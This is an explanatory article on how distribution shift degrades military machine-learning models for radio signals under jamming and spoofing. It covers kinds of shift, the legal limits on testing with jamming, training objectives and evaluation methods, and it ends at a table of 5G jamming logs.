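# Distribution Shift in Military AI under Electronic Warfare

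## What distribution shift and electronic warfare are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training fits a model to the patterns in its examples, but those patterns may not hold elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness are different.

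Electronic warfare creates the same problem for models that depend on radio. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) defines it as military activity that uses electromagnetic energy to control the electromagnetic spectrum and attack an enemy. Electronic attack degrades or denies an opponent's use of the spectrum, and electronic protection keeps it open for one's own side. Electronic warfare support finds and catalogues friendly and hostile transmissions. Models that identify unknown radio signals are part of electronic warfare support, while models that detect jamming are part of electronic protection. Both have to work while an opponent's electronic attack is changing what their receivers pick up.

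Engineers mostly gather or simulate training data in a permissive environment, where no opponent is interfering with sensors, signals or links. Militaries then use the model in a contested environment, where an opponent is interfering with them. The conditions represented in the training data are the source domain, and the conditions of use are the target domain.

### One signal, from transmitter to output

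Suppose a drone is sending video to its pilot by radio, and enemy operators at a listening post want to know what sort of transmission it is. They run a modulation classifier, a model that needs no cooperation from the sender to identify how a radio signal encodes its data.

The drone's transmitter produces a wave at a fixed carrier frequency and encodes data by changing the wave's amplitude and phase. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online radio textbook, shows that two numbers, I and Q, are enough to describe the wave at any moment. The wave is the sum of a cosine of size I and a sine of size Q, with amplitude √(I² + Q²) and phase arctan(Q/I). For example, I = 0.7 and Q = −0.4 represent a wave with an amplitude of 0.81 and a phase of about −30 degrees.

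At the listening post, an antenna turns the wave back into a voltage. A mixer multiplies that voltage by a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, which removes the carrier, and two converters turn the two resulting signals into numbers. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz produces two million pairs of these numbers, called IQ samples, a second. The classifier takes a short stretch of them as a table with two rows, the input format in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), and picks one modulation from a fixed list. The post sends that answer to its headquarters over a data link.

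Unwanted energy enters a receiver through its antenna and also arises in its own circuits. In *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026) write each IQ sample as a sum, x = s + i + w, where s is the wanted signal, i is interference and w is noise. Warm electronics always produce some noise. The classifier receives only the sum x.

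The term i includes jamming, spoofing and replay. Jamming means transmitting energy that drowns out a wanted signal. Accidental interference has the same effect on a receiver, and *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023) distinguishes the two only by intent.

Spoofing means transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as real. It usually affects receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, whose signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Because a false signal has the same structure as a real one, it can do harm at much lower power than ordinary interference, according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body of air traffic control providers. Aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, but they do not automatically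 detect spoofing, and the false position can persist after the spoofer stops transmitting.

In a replay attack, which the navigation literature calls meaconing, the attacker amplifies genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasts them late, so the receiver computes a wrong position or time. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) notes that authentication does not prevent this, because the replayed signal is authentic. The delay can reveal the attack if the receiver has an accurate clock and a rough estimate of its position. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal separately can change the computed position without changing the computed time. Attackers often jam the receiver first to break its lock on the real satellites, then transmit their own signals.

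Digital links carry data in packets. When a receiver cannot decode a packet, its data is lost and the software that uses it gets a gap instead of a reading. Jamming on a different frequency can also interrupt a link. For example, pilots and controllers exchange text messages over a data link that stamps each message with the time from the aircraft's clock. When someone jams satellite navigation, the clock stops updating the stamp, and CANSO reports that the messages become unavailable, even though the link's own frequency may be clear.

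### Signal-to-noise ratio and decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB), calculated as 10 × log₁₀ of the ratio. At 10 dB the signal is 10 times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB it is 100 times as powerful. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and a negative value means the signal is weaker than the noise.

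If the noise at the listening post has a power of 1, a drone signal 20 dB above it has a power of 100. A jammer then comes on with a power at the antenna 10 dB above the signal's, or 1,000. The ratio of signal to noise plus jamming is now 100 / (1 + 1,000), which is about 0.1, or −10 dB. The ratio has fallen by 30 dB, although the drone is transmitting as before. The original noise now has so little effect that a receiver with no noise of its own would improve the ratio by less than a hundredth of a decibel.

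But jammers of equal power can do different amounts of harm. Heublein and colleagues calculate the damage to a satellite receiver from the overlap between jammer and signal, κ = ∫ |H(f)|² S(f) J(f) df. Here S and J describe how the signal and jammer spread their power over the frequencies f, and H describes how much the receiver's filters let through at each frequency. A jammer does less damage when it puts its energy where the signal has little power or where the filters block it. The shape of the interference also affects a classifier. A steady tone and broadband noise can both lower the SNR to −10 dB but produce very different IQ samples, so SNR alone is a poor description of a target domain.

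### Four ways the data can change

Statisticians describe a domain by a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x together with its correct label y. For the listening post, x is a stretch of IQ samples and y the true modulation. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in training differs from P(x, y) in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

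where P(y | x) is the probability of a label once the input is known. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates the familiar kinds of shift as changes in one of these factors while its partner stays put.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), does not. A jamming classifier trained on recordings from an open hillside faces this shift in a town, where buildings reflect and block the same jammers' signals. Heublein and colleagues measured something close to this at Jammertest, an event in Norway where participants record live jamming and spoofing outdoors. Their classifiers reached nearly 99% accuracy within one test area but did substantially worse across areas.

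Inputs can change for several reasons at once. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) lists four for sonar-like signals, all with counterparts in radio: a different noise level, unfamiliar propagation, carrier frequencies and symbol rates absent from training, and the gap between simulated and measured data. Not all of these are strictly covariate shift, because extra noise makes some previously clear readings ambiguous, which also changes P(y | x).

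Label shift is a change in class frequencies, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a jamming detector might be trained in peacetime, when jamming is rare, and then deployed to a front where jammers run for half the day. Jammed minutes look the same as they did in training but are far more common, so an alarm threshold tuned for rare jamming is too high.

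Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the same input now needs a different label. For example, a model that sorts transmissions into civilian and military may have been trained on data in which the video link of a cheap commercial drone is civilian. At the front, the identical transmission comes from a reconnaissance drone and should be labelled military. More varied recordings of the old situation will not help, because they would still carry the old label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the inputs mean. The model has to be given information about the change, possibly through newly labelled examples.

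The last possibility is a class that training never included. For example, an opponent may switch on a wartime reserve mode, a signal it kept unused in peacetime so that nobody could study it. A classifier with a fixed list of answers will still assign the signal to one of them, possibly with a high score.

The names for types of distribution shift are not settled. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to organize them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates a popular taxonomy of covariate shift, prior probability (or label) shift, concept shift and "other". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats new classes as a form of concept shift, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls their appearance semantic shift. For military signals, it seems better to keep new classes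 separate from changed meanings. Analysts can relabel old recordings of a commercial drone if its meaning changes, but they have no recordings to relabel for a signal that no one has yet received.

### Counting the errors

The measured harm from a shift depends on which errors one counts. A detector's recall is the share of real events it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The F1-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when precision and recall are both high. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free cases that the detector wrongly flags. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

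*O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026) shows why a single score is not enough to judge a jamming detector. The study recorded about 25 hours of jamming on a 5G mobile network testbed, in eight separate logs, and compared trained models with a set of statistical rules that need no training. On one three-hour log with jamming bursts of random length, the best conventional machine-learning classifier had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.29. Every alarm it raised was correct, so an operator watching only the alarms would have seen no errors, but the classifier missed 71% of the jammed samples.

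On their default settings, the statistical rules caught more attacks than classifiers trained on part of the same log, but they also raised more false alarms. Averaged over the eight logs, the rules had a recall of 0.971 and a false-alarm rate of 17.6%, compared with 0.890 and 2.2% for the classifiers. Gopal and colleagues prefer the rules for military use because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

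That preference depends on how common jamming is. At the averaged rates, about 85% of the rules' alarms are real if half of all samples are jammed. If only one sample in a hundred is jammed, about 5% are real, or some eighteen false alarms for every true one. Label shift alone causes this drop in precision, while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. This is a good reason to distrust a precision figure from a test set whose mix of classes is not expected in the field.

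### Three causes of failure

A low score in a contested environment may have causes other than distribution shift. Suppose the listening post stops reporting the drone after the jammer comes on. If the drone's signal is still usable and the classifier fails because it learned only from unjammed recordings, the cause is distribution shift. The remedies are broader training data or adaptation, which means adjusting the model with data from the target conditions.

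Jamming may instead destroy the information that identifies the modulation. If the received samples look the same whichever modulation the drone is using, then P(y | x) equals P(y), and the best any model can do is name the most common class every time. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce, from inherent randomness such as thermal noise, which can be described statistically but not removed. They add that the boundary is not strict. In radio, it often depends on the equipment. A receiver with several antennas can use the direction of arrival to filter out a jammer that a single-antenna receiver cannot, a technique included in the survey by Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues (2025), *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management*.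 The extra antennas help by providing new measurements, and a better model working on the original samples could not achieve the same result.

Whether information is lost also depends on what the system needs to detect or recover. At −10 dB, the drone's modulation may be unrecoverable, while jamming has become easy to detect. In the Gopal experiments, the trained detectors did best on logs with strong jamming, with F1-scores of about 0.98 or higher.

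The remaining cause is the radio hardware. The receiver may have stopped delivering samples, leaving the classifier with no input, or the link to headquarters may have dropped, so that a correct answer never arrived. Retraining the classifier cannot fix either failure. Gopal and colleagues saw a similar failure at high jammer power, when the receiver could not complete any signal-strength measurements and the number per reporting interval fell to zero. Their rules treat an empty interval as evidence of jamming by itself, which works because empty intervals did not occur in normal operation.

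Adversarial perturbations differ from distribution shift, though people often discuss the two together. The attacker uses knowledge of a particular model, or of a stand-in for it, to compute a small change to the signal that makes the model output a wrong class. Random noise of the same power would usually be much less effective. A jammer's operator, by contrast, does not need to know that a model exists. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* treats domain shift and adversarial attack as two problems that a classifier may face together, and a defence against one does not necessarily work against the other.

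The log on which recall fell to 0.29 shows how to tell the causes apart. The untrained rules caught 96% of the jammed samples in that recording, so the receiver was delivering usable data and the jamming had left a plain trace in it. Classifiers trained on the other seven logs reached a recall of 0.98, which leaves the first classifier and its training data as the remaining explanation. Gopal and colleagues call the failure distribution shift. That is probably right, but the term is loose here because the classifier had learned from the first 70% of the same log, so any change happened within three hours on one testbed. The recovery has a fairly ordinary explanation, since one of the seven other logs was an 18-hour recording with the same jammer power and the same range of burst lengths.

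## Why training data lack wartime conditions

Gopal and colleagues could repair their classifier because they had seven other recordings of jamming to train it on. Military developers often have no comparable recordings. Vasankari (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *War Machine Learning* that the main constraint on military AI is the supply of usable data, not the choice of algorithm. For models that work on radio signals, the first obstacle to getting such data is legal.

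### Peacetime limits on jamming

A jammer can block any receiver in range that uses the same frequencies, including those in ambulances and airliners. Section 333 of the US Communications Act therefore forbids anyone to interfere wilfully or maliciously with licensed or government radio stations. On 2 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio, clarified in two rulings how the ban applies to equipment that jams drones.

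The federal government is exempt from the Section 333 ban. The FCC reasons in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) that the ban applies to any "person", a word that courts presume does not include the government. A contractor shares the exemption if it works for an agency with counter-drone authority and that agency controls the equipment and supervises its use.

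A company without a government contract needs an experimental licence to jam a drone's radio link. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026) permits this if the company operates both the jammer and the drone, causes no harmful interference to anyone else, and is testing for eventual government or police use. The FCC reasons that interference means unwanted energy, and a company that jams its own drone wants the drone to receive that energy. The permission also covers tests of how well a drone resists jamming, which would produce training data from the company's own control link under attack. It does not cover jamming satellite navigation, so the company gains no new right to record a jammed GPS receiver outdoors.

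Military units are exempt from section 333 but must still clear their jamming with civilian agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011), since replaced by later editions, gives jamming outside the military's electronic warfare ranges no recognized claim to the spectrum and allows it only if it does not harm authorized users. The U.S. Army's *Multi-Domain Operations Range Guide* (2024) directs units to apply at least 90 days ahead. The FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reply with the frequencies the unit may use within the band it requested. Recordings from the exercise will therefore contain no jamming on the frequencies the agencies withheld, which an enemy has no reason to avoid.

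Only two US sites, White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range, regularly host jamming of GPS and cellular signals, according to Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025). Other bases need the FAA's permission each time, and by December 2025 it had issued only ten advisories of GPS interruptions that year. Instructors at the Army's special warfare school planned to take their North Carolina drone course to a range in Alabama, where they could jam other signals but not GPS.

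In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited five companies to test drones and radios in Alaska against simulated enemy jamming. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*. Several struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes. Jamming and immature technology both contributed, so the trial does not measure distribution shift, but it shows how late some developers first test their systems in contested conditions.

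The Army has since tried to widen access. In June 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Army would look into adding jamming to its ranges (CBS News, *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*, 2026). In August, it opened four US ranges and one in Morocco to companies, with no government contract required. Driscoll pledged access within 30 days, compared with earlier waits of 12 to 18 months (Associated Press, *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies*, 2026). The long waits were mainly for White Sands (Breaking Defense, 2026).

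Much of this new range time is for flying drones and firing missiles. *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (U.S. Army, 2026) lists only one scheduled jamming event, a week in September at Camp Grayling in Michigan, which was meant to imitate conditions in Ukraine and expected to recur every quarter. *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reports that by October the Air Force was also preparing to open ranges to approved companies.

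More jamming also means more risk to civilians. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a ridge in New Mexico while the military was jamming GPS at White Sands, killing all four people aboard. Vincent (2026) reports in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* that the pilot had told controllers about jamming, but investigators have not determined the cause of the crash. Lisa Dyer, who heads the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group, wants the military to find a larger range. If investigators blame the jamming, permission for GPS tests will probably become harder to get, and GPS is already the hardest signal to test.

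### Signals kept in reserve

Even with unlimited range time, developers would mostly record their own side's jammers and imitations of the enemy's. To imitate an enemy signal, engineers need a recording or a good description of it, and militaries withhold wartime reserve modes to keep the other side from getting either. For example, a radar crew might use a few frequencies and pulse patterns in exercises, when foreign aircraft and satellites are listening, and save others for war. Commanders have good reason not to use a reserve mode until the stakes are high, because it is most useful before the other side has recorded it and adjusted.

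In JED's *Why EW Training Must Shift from Fixed Threats to Dynamic Adaptability* (2025), David Coyle says a modern system has hundreds to thousands of modes, some of which may never have been seen or collected. Coyle, a US Air Force veteran, has a commercial interest in the problem being large because his company makes programmable threat emitters. But the U.S. Army guide also warns that enemy signals can be hard to record.

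The guide describes problems that arise when trainers rely on recordings. One commercial emulator only plays back recorded IQ samples and works between 30 and 500 MHz. An enemy radio operator who is jammed at 55 MHz might move to 1.5 GHz, which is outside the emulator's range. Data collected against this emulator would show the enemy's normal behaviour but not its reaction to jamming. Most emulators also fail to reproduce how a radar sweeps its beam, which is a key clue to the radar's type, so a classifier trained on their output cannot learn that clue.

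A force's own reserve modes will also be missing from a signal classifier's training data if the developers do not have clearance to see them. The classifier may then label friendly transmissions in these modes as unknown or hostile on the first day of a war.

### Recordings that developers cannot use

Many useful recordings exist but do not reach the people who train models. The U.S. Army guide refers soldiers to classified networks for details of enemy emitters. Signals intelligence staff must submit a plan at least 45 days before collecting signals in a training exercise, so the rules restrict recording as well as jamming. The equipment also uses several file formats, and units must check whether they can convert between them.

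Organizations whose data are scattered among them can use federated learning to train a shared model by exchanging model updates while keeping their recordings to themselves. Vasankari proposes it for large general-purpose military models. It could also help allies train on radio recordings they will not show each other, but it cannot supply data on conditions that none of them has recorded.

Wartime recordings are also hard to label. On a test range, the transmitter's log gives the true modulation of every signal, but on a battlefield only the enemy knows it for certain, and analysts have to work it out from the recording. This is easiest when the signal is strong, clear and familiar, so the labelled part of a battlefield archive will tend to leave out weak, jammed and new signals, which are the ones a model most needs. A test set drawn from the same archive has the same bias, so it will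 make the model look better than it is.

### What simulators leave out

Simulation avoids many of these obstacles. Jamming a simulated radio requires no licence, and every simulated sample comes with a correct label, but realism is hard to achieve. A simple simulator adds together an ideal signal, an ideal jammer and random noise. It leaves out the drift of oscillators, the distortion of strong signals by amplifiers, and the delayed copies of a wave that reach the antenna after bouncing off hills and buildings. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and Vasankari found that a lack of realistic simulators and operational data hampers its transfer to real use.

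Jamming makes the hardware effects missing from simulated data more important. Suppose a receiver has an 8-bit converter, which outputs whole numbers from −128 to 127, and a jammer arrives 40 dB above the wanted signal, or at 100 times its amplitude. The receiver turns down its gain until the jammer just fits the converter's range, so the wanted signal moves the reading by only about one step in either direction. A simulator that stores its samples as high-precision decimals preserves the signal almost perfectly, but rounding in the real receiver destroys some of the information. Rounding also leaves patterns that a model could have learned to handle if its training data had included them.

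### An opponent who chooses the conditions

Developers of self-driving cars have similar problems, since they lack data on rare weather and their simulators also leave things out. But unlike the weather, a jammer's operator can adapt, by seeing which drones get through and then doing more of whatever stops them. The distribution of conditions in use therefore depends on the model the defender deploys.

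The Second World War contest over radar shows how quickly this can make old data misleading. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of aluminium-coated paper strips, code-named Window, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. Both sides had known about the method for some time but had held it back for fear that the other would copy it. Such strips reflect best when they are about half as long as the radar's wavelength, or roughly 27 cm for German radars working near 560 MHz. German night fighters then changed to a radar working near 90 MHz, where half a wavelength is about 1.7 metres. The existing strips did little against it, and the British made longer ones only after capturing one of the new radars in July 1944. A record of German radar frequencies from early 1943 would have been a poor guide to those used in 1944, partly because the strips had given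 the Germans a reason to change them.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research institute RAND observe that each side in this contest had to recognize when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement, and that the faster side gained an advantage.

### Average-case and worst-case training

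A two-move game can describe the situation. The defender chooses a model θ, and then the opponent chooses a condition e from a feasible set U, which contains every kind of interference the opponent can produce. The defender wants to minimize the model's error rate in that condition, L(θ, e), and the opponent wants to maximize it.

Ordinary training ignores the second move. It minimizes the average error, weighting each condition by its frequency p(e) in past data:

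min over θ of Σ p(e) L(θ, e)

Worst-case training assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging condition:

min over θ of [ max over e in U of L(θ, e) ]

Suppose the listening post can choose between two modulation classifiers. In its past recordings, 90% of the jamming was steady tones and 10% was short pulses. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Classifier | Error under tones | Error under pulses | Average at past frequencies | Worst case |
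|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 15% |

Average-case training selects A because, if the opponent doesn't adapt, A's error rate is 7.8% and B's is 10.5%. If the opponent notices that pulses work and uses nothing else, A's error rate rises to 60%, while B's rises only to 15%. B is already the better choice once pulses make up more than about 15% of the jamming.

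This suggests a compromise in which the defender guards against every mix of conditions within some distance of the past mix. A distance of zero gives average-case training, and a large enough distance gives worst-case training. Choosing the distance requires guessing how far and how fast the opponent can adapt, which past data cannot determine.

Worst-case training may be too pessimistic because it assumes the opponent knows the model's weaknesses perfectly. Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters in the related case of adversarial perturbations, using a small set of everyday images. Attackers with full knowledge of the classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% on clean images to 8%, and attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, although the researchers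 caution that results will vary between models. A jammer's operator may need even less knowledge, since trial and error in the field can reveal what works.

They also tested a defence that resembles a wartime reserve mode. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, deploys one, and holds the rest in reserve in case an opponent steals it. They concluded that this generally does more harm than good unless data are unlimited, because training each model on less data makes it weaker. Military signal data are already scarce, so the loss in performance could be severe.

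### Why the feasible set is hard to specify

A worst-case objective protects only against conditions in U, so the defender has to decide which conditions to include. One obstacle is the number of combinations. Ten settings each for a single jammer's power, bandwidth, centre frequency, pulse length, repetition rate and distance give a million conditions, and a second jammer adds more. Reserve modes are even harder to include because the defender does not know what they are.

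Making U very large does not solve this. If U includes jamming so strong that the received samples carry no trace of the modulation, and there are ten equally common modulations, every classifier will be wrong 90% of the time under that jamming. A and B then have the same worst-case error, so minimizing it gives no reason to prefer either. Training would concentrate on a condition in which no model can do better than chance.

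A better objective is regret, the difference between the model's error and the lowest error any model could achieve in the same condition:

R(θ, e) = L(θ, e) − L*(e)

Where jamming has destroyed the information, the model's error equals the lowest achievable error, L*(e), and the regret is zero, so training concentrates on failures that a better model could avoid. But L*(e) is unknown. Researchers usually substitute an in-domain reference, the score of a model trained and tested in the target conditions, which requires the missing wartime data.

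### How far physics limits the opponent

One can reasonably argue that this overstates the opponent's power. Physics limits what jammers can do, and they cost money and attract fire. If these limits are tight enough, developers can prepare training data before a war that covers most of what an opponent could do during it.

Power is the clearest limit on a jammer. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance. Suppose a drone transmits 1 watt from 5 km away, and the signal from a jammer 20 km away must reach the listening post 10 dB (ten times) stronger than the drone's. With similar antennas, the jammer needs 10 × (20/5)² = 160 watts. If its operator does not know which of ten channels the post is listening to and must cover them all equally, it needs 1,600 watts. A transmitter that strong is easy to find, and according to the U.S. Army guide, the time between detecting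 an emission and artillery landing on its source is eight minutes in current conflicts. The receiver's filters further limit the jammer operator's options.

Zhang and colleagues similarly judge that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because such attacks require detailed knowledge, are hard to deliver, and often have cheaper and more effective alternatives. This is reassuring about carefully computed perturbations but less so about distribution shift, since ordinary jamming may well be one of the cheaper alternatives.

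Physics seems to limit the power, distance and bandwidth of wartime signals enough that developers can calculate sensible ranges for all three and generate training data across them. Developers have little excuse if a model fails inside those ranges. Physics limits the shape and timing of a signal much less, because an operator with a programmable radio can change a waveform in software without using more power. Power is also a weak limit on attacks against satellite navigation, because the genuine signals are so faint.

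Developers can therefore prepare for many of the feasible conditions, but some will still be new when they appear. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software patch or countermeasure takes days to weeks and that installing an update takes hours. They do not estimate how long it takes to notice that a model has started to fail, which they say depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical alerts.

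## How the gap is measured

Spot checks in the field find a failure only after it has begun. A developer can find some failures earlier, but only with test data that differ from the training data in roughly the way field data will. Many jamming detectors have never been tested this way. Gopal and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate them under fairly uniform conditions, which makes the detectors look better than they will be in use.

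Measuring the gap takes at least three scores. Suppose the listening post's modulation classifier is right 98% of the time on unjammed test recordings and 60% of the time on jammed ones. A second model, trained and tested on jammed recordings, scores 75%, which serves as the in-domain reference. Better training data could then recover about 15 of the 38 lost points. The other 23 were probably lost because jamming destroyed information in the signal, although a better model might recover some of them. Testers should count receiver outages separately.

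### Random splits and splits by time

The simplest test is a random split, in which developers shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes setting aside 10 to 30% as common practice and tells testers to verify that the resulting parts are statistically similar. That similarity helps testers check whether a model has merely memorized its examples, but it also makes the source and target domains the same, so the score doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times with different parts held back, gives a steadier score but has the same limitation.

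Randomly splitting radio recordings into training and test sets can mislead by overstating a detector's performance. Stretches of signal a few milliseconds apart share a transmitter, a receiver, a location and often a single burst of jamming. Some features also share measurements. If a detector uses averages over the last 20 measurements, two consecutive averages have 19 in common. When shuffling puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector is tested largely on data it has already seen.

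A split by time avoids most of this by training on the earlier part of the data and testing on the later part. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald et al., 2024) recommends tests on separate segments of a dataset for any AI used in cybersecurity. Such tests can show how fast a model's performance decays, which can be used to estimate how long it will last before it needs complete retraining. For example, a model that starts at 96% accuracy and loses 1.5 percentage points a month will reach a minimum acceptable accuracy of 90% after four months.

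Steier and colleagues studied network intrusions and malware, and performance may not decay as steadily under jamming. Germany changed the band of its night-fighter radars because British metal strips had made the old one unusable. A decay rate measured over quiet months would not have predicted when that change happened or how much it mattered.

### Tests on held-out environments

A held-out-environment test excludes a whole site, receiver or recording from training, then scores the model on it. When data are scarce, testers usually repeat the process, holding out each environment once and training on all the others.

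The data that testers hold out determines what they can claim about a model. If they hold out one recording and train on others from the same receiver, they test the model on new events with familiar hardware. They have to hold out the receiver to learn whether the model depends on that receiver's distortions, and the site to learn whether it depends on the terrain. Heublein and colleagues held out sites at Jammertest, and their near-perfect classifiers got worse in the unfamiliar areas.

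Developers must also avoid using the held-out data to design the model. If they look at the score on the held-out environment, adjust the model and test again, they are fitting the model to that environment by hand. They should choose settings using only the training environments and test on the held-out one at the end.

### Sweeps over jamming strength

One environment usually contains only a few jammer settings, so testing in it may reveal a failure without showing where it begins. A sweep changes one condition and holds the others fixed. At the listening post, testers could replay the same drone signal into the receiver while raising the jammer's power from 10 dB below the signal's to 30 dB above it in 2 dB steps. They would score the classifier and an in-domain reference at each step.

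The two curves should nearly meet at both ends, because both models succeed under weak jamming and neither can succeed under very strong jamming. Distribution shift shows up at the jamming levels in between, where the reference model still works and the deployed classifier does not, so most tests should use those levels. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly notes that testing a system in conditions where it is already known to fail, or to succeed easily, produces little useful evidence.

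The mean score over a sweep is hard to interpret because it depends on where the sweep stops. Suppose a sweep starts at -10 dB of jamming and rises in 2 dB steps, and a classifier scores 95% at every step up to 10 dB and 10% at every step beyond. Its mean is 54.5% if the sweep runs to 30 dB and 81.9% if it stops at 14 dB. The jamming strength at which the score collapses and how suddenly it does so are more useful, but they apply only to the kind of jammer tested. A classifier that tolerates a steady tone at 20 dB may fail under much weaker pulses.

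### Distances between feature distributions

The tests described so far need labelled data from the target domain or a good imitation of it. A unit can calculate distances between feature distributions from unlabelled field recordings, because the calculation uses only inputs. A feature is a number computed from the input, such as average signal strength.

Steier and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test finds the point where this share differs most between the source and target data:

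D = max over x of | F_source(x) − F_target(x) |

If 10% of training recordings and 70% of field recordings have an SNR at or below 5 dB, D is at least 0.6. With 100 recordings in each set, the test at its usual 5% threshold flags any D above about 0.19. With 50,000 in each, it flags anything above about 0.009, a difference that may have no practical effect. The test will therefore almost always flag a shift between large radio datasets.

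Testing features separately also misses changes in how they vary together. On a clear link, received power and SNR tend to rise together. Under jamming, received power can rise while SNR falls. If each feature's own distribution stays the same, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't detect the change. One remedy is to train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is ε, the gap can be measured as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

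Distances between training inputs and field inputs do not measure how much accuracy a model loses. When a military starts using a commercial drone, the drone's video link becomes a military signal. The inputs are unchanged, so the distance is zero, but the old label is now wrong every time. Conversely, doubling a receiver's gain changes every raw reading but may not reduce accuracy if the software rescales its inputs. Distances are most useful for deciding which recordings to label next.

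The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of military AI, suggests measuring how closely the test data match both the training data and the operational environment. Even a large test set is a poor check on distribution shift if it is very similar to the training data.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of clean inputs and 40% of jammed ones, and a share q of its test set is jammed. Its average accuracy is

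(1 − q) × 98% + q × 40%

Suppose a classifier is correct on 98% of clean inputs and 40% of jammed ones. Its average accuracy is 95.1% if 5% of the test inputs are jammed and 57.4% if 70% are. The average falls below 90% once about 14% are jammed. A buyer who sees only the 95.1% average cannot tell that the classifier is wrong on most jammed inputs. Reporting the two scores separately shows this and lets a commander calculate the average for whatever mix seems likely.

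Accuracy can also be high because the important event is rare. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. The F1-score avoids this problem but weighs precision and recall equally, and according to the guidebook, decision-makers are probably not indifferent between models with the same F1. Averaging over environments can also hide poor performance in one of them. In the Gopal study, the best conventional classifiers had a mean recall of 0.89 when trained and tested within each log, but their recall was 0.29 on one log and averaged about 0.98 on the other seven.

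### Eight logs from one 5G testbed

Gopal and colleagues published their study in October 2026, and it uses both a split by time and a held-out test on the same data. Every log comes from the same 5G testbed and frequency band, with these differences:

| Log | Devices | Length | Jammer gain | Burst length | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 h | 48 dB | 60 s | 12,186 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 h | 48 dB | 60 s | 7,468 |
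| 3 | 2 | 42 min | 48 dB | 60 s | 5,132 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 h | 48 dB | 60 s | 2,811 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 h | 48 dB | 30 s | 4,750 |
| 6 | 1 | 15 min | 45 dB | 60 s | 926 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 h | 45 dB | 10–30 s | 10,981 |
| 8 | 1 | 18 h | 45 dB | 10–30 s | 65,075 |

The two gain settings differ by only a factor of two in power, so comparing them is not a sweep over jamming strength. The paper calls the logs eight environments, but they do not come from eight independent sites.

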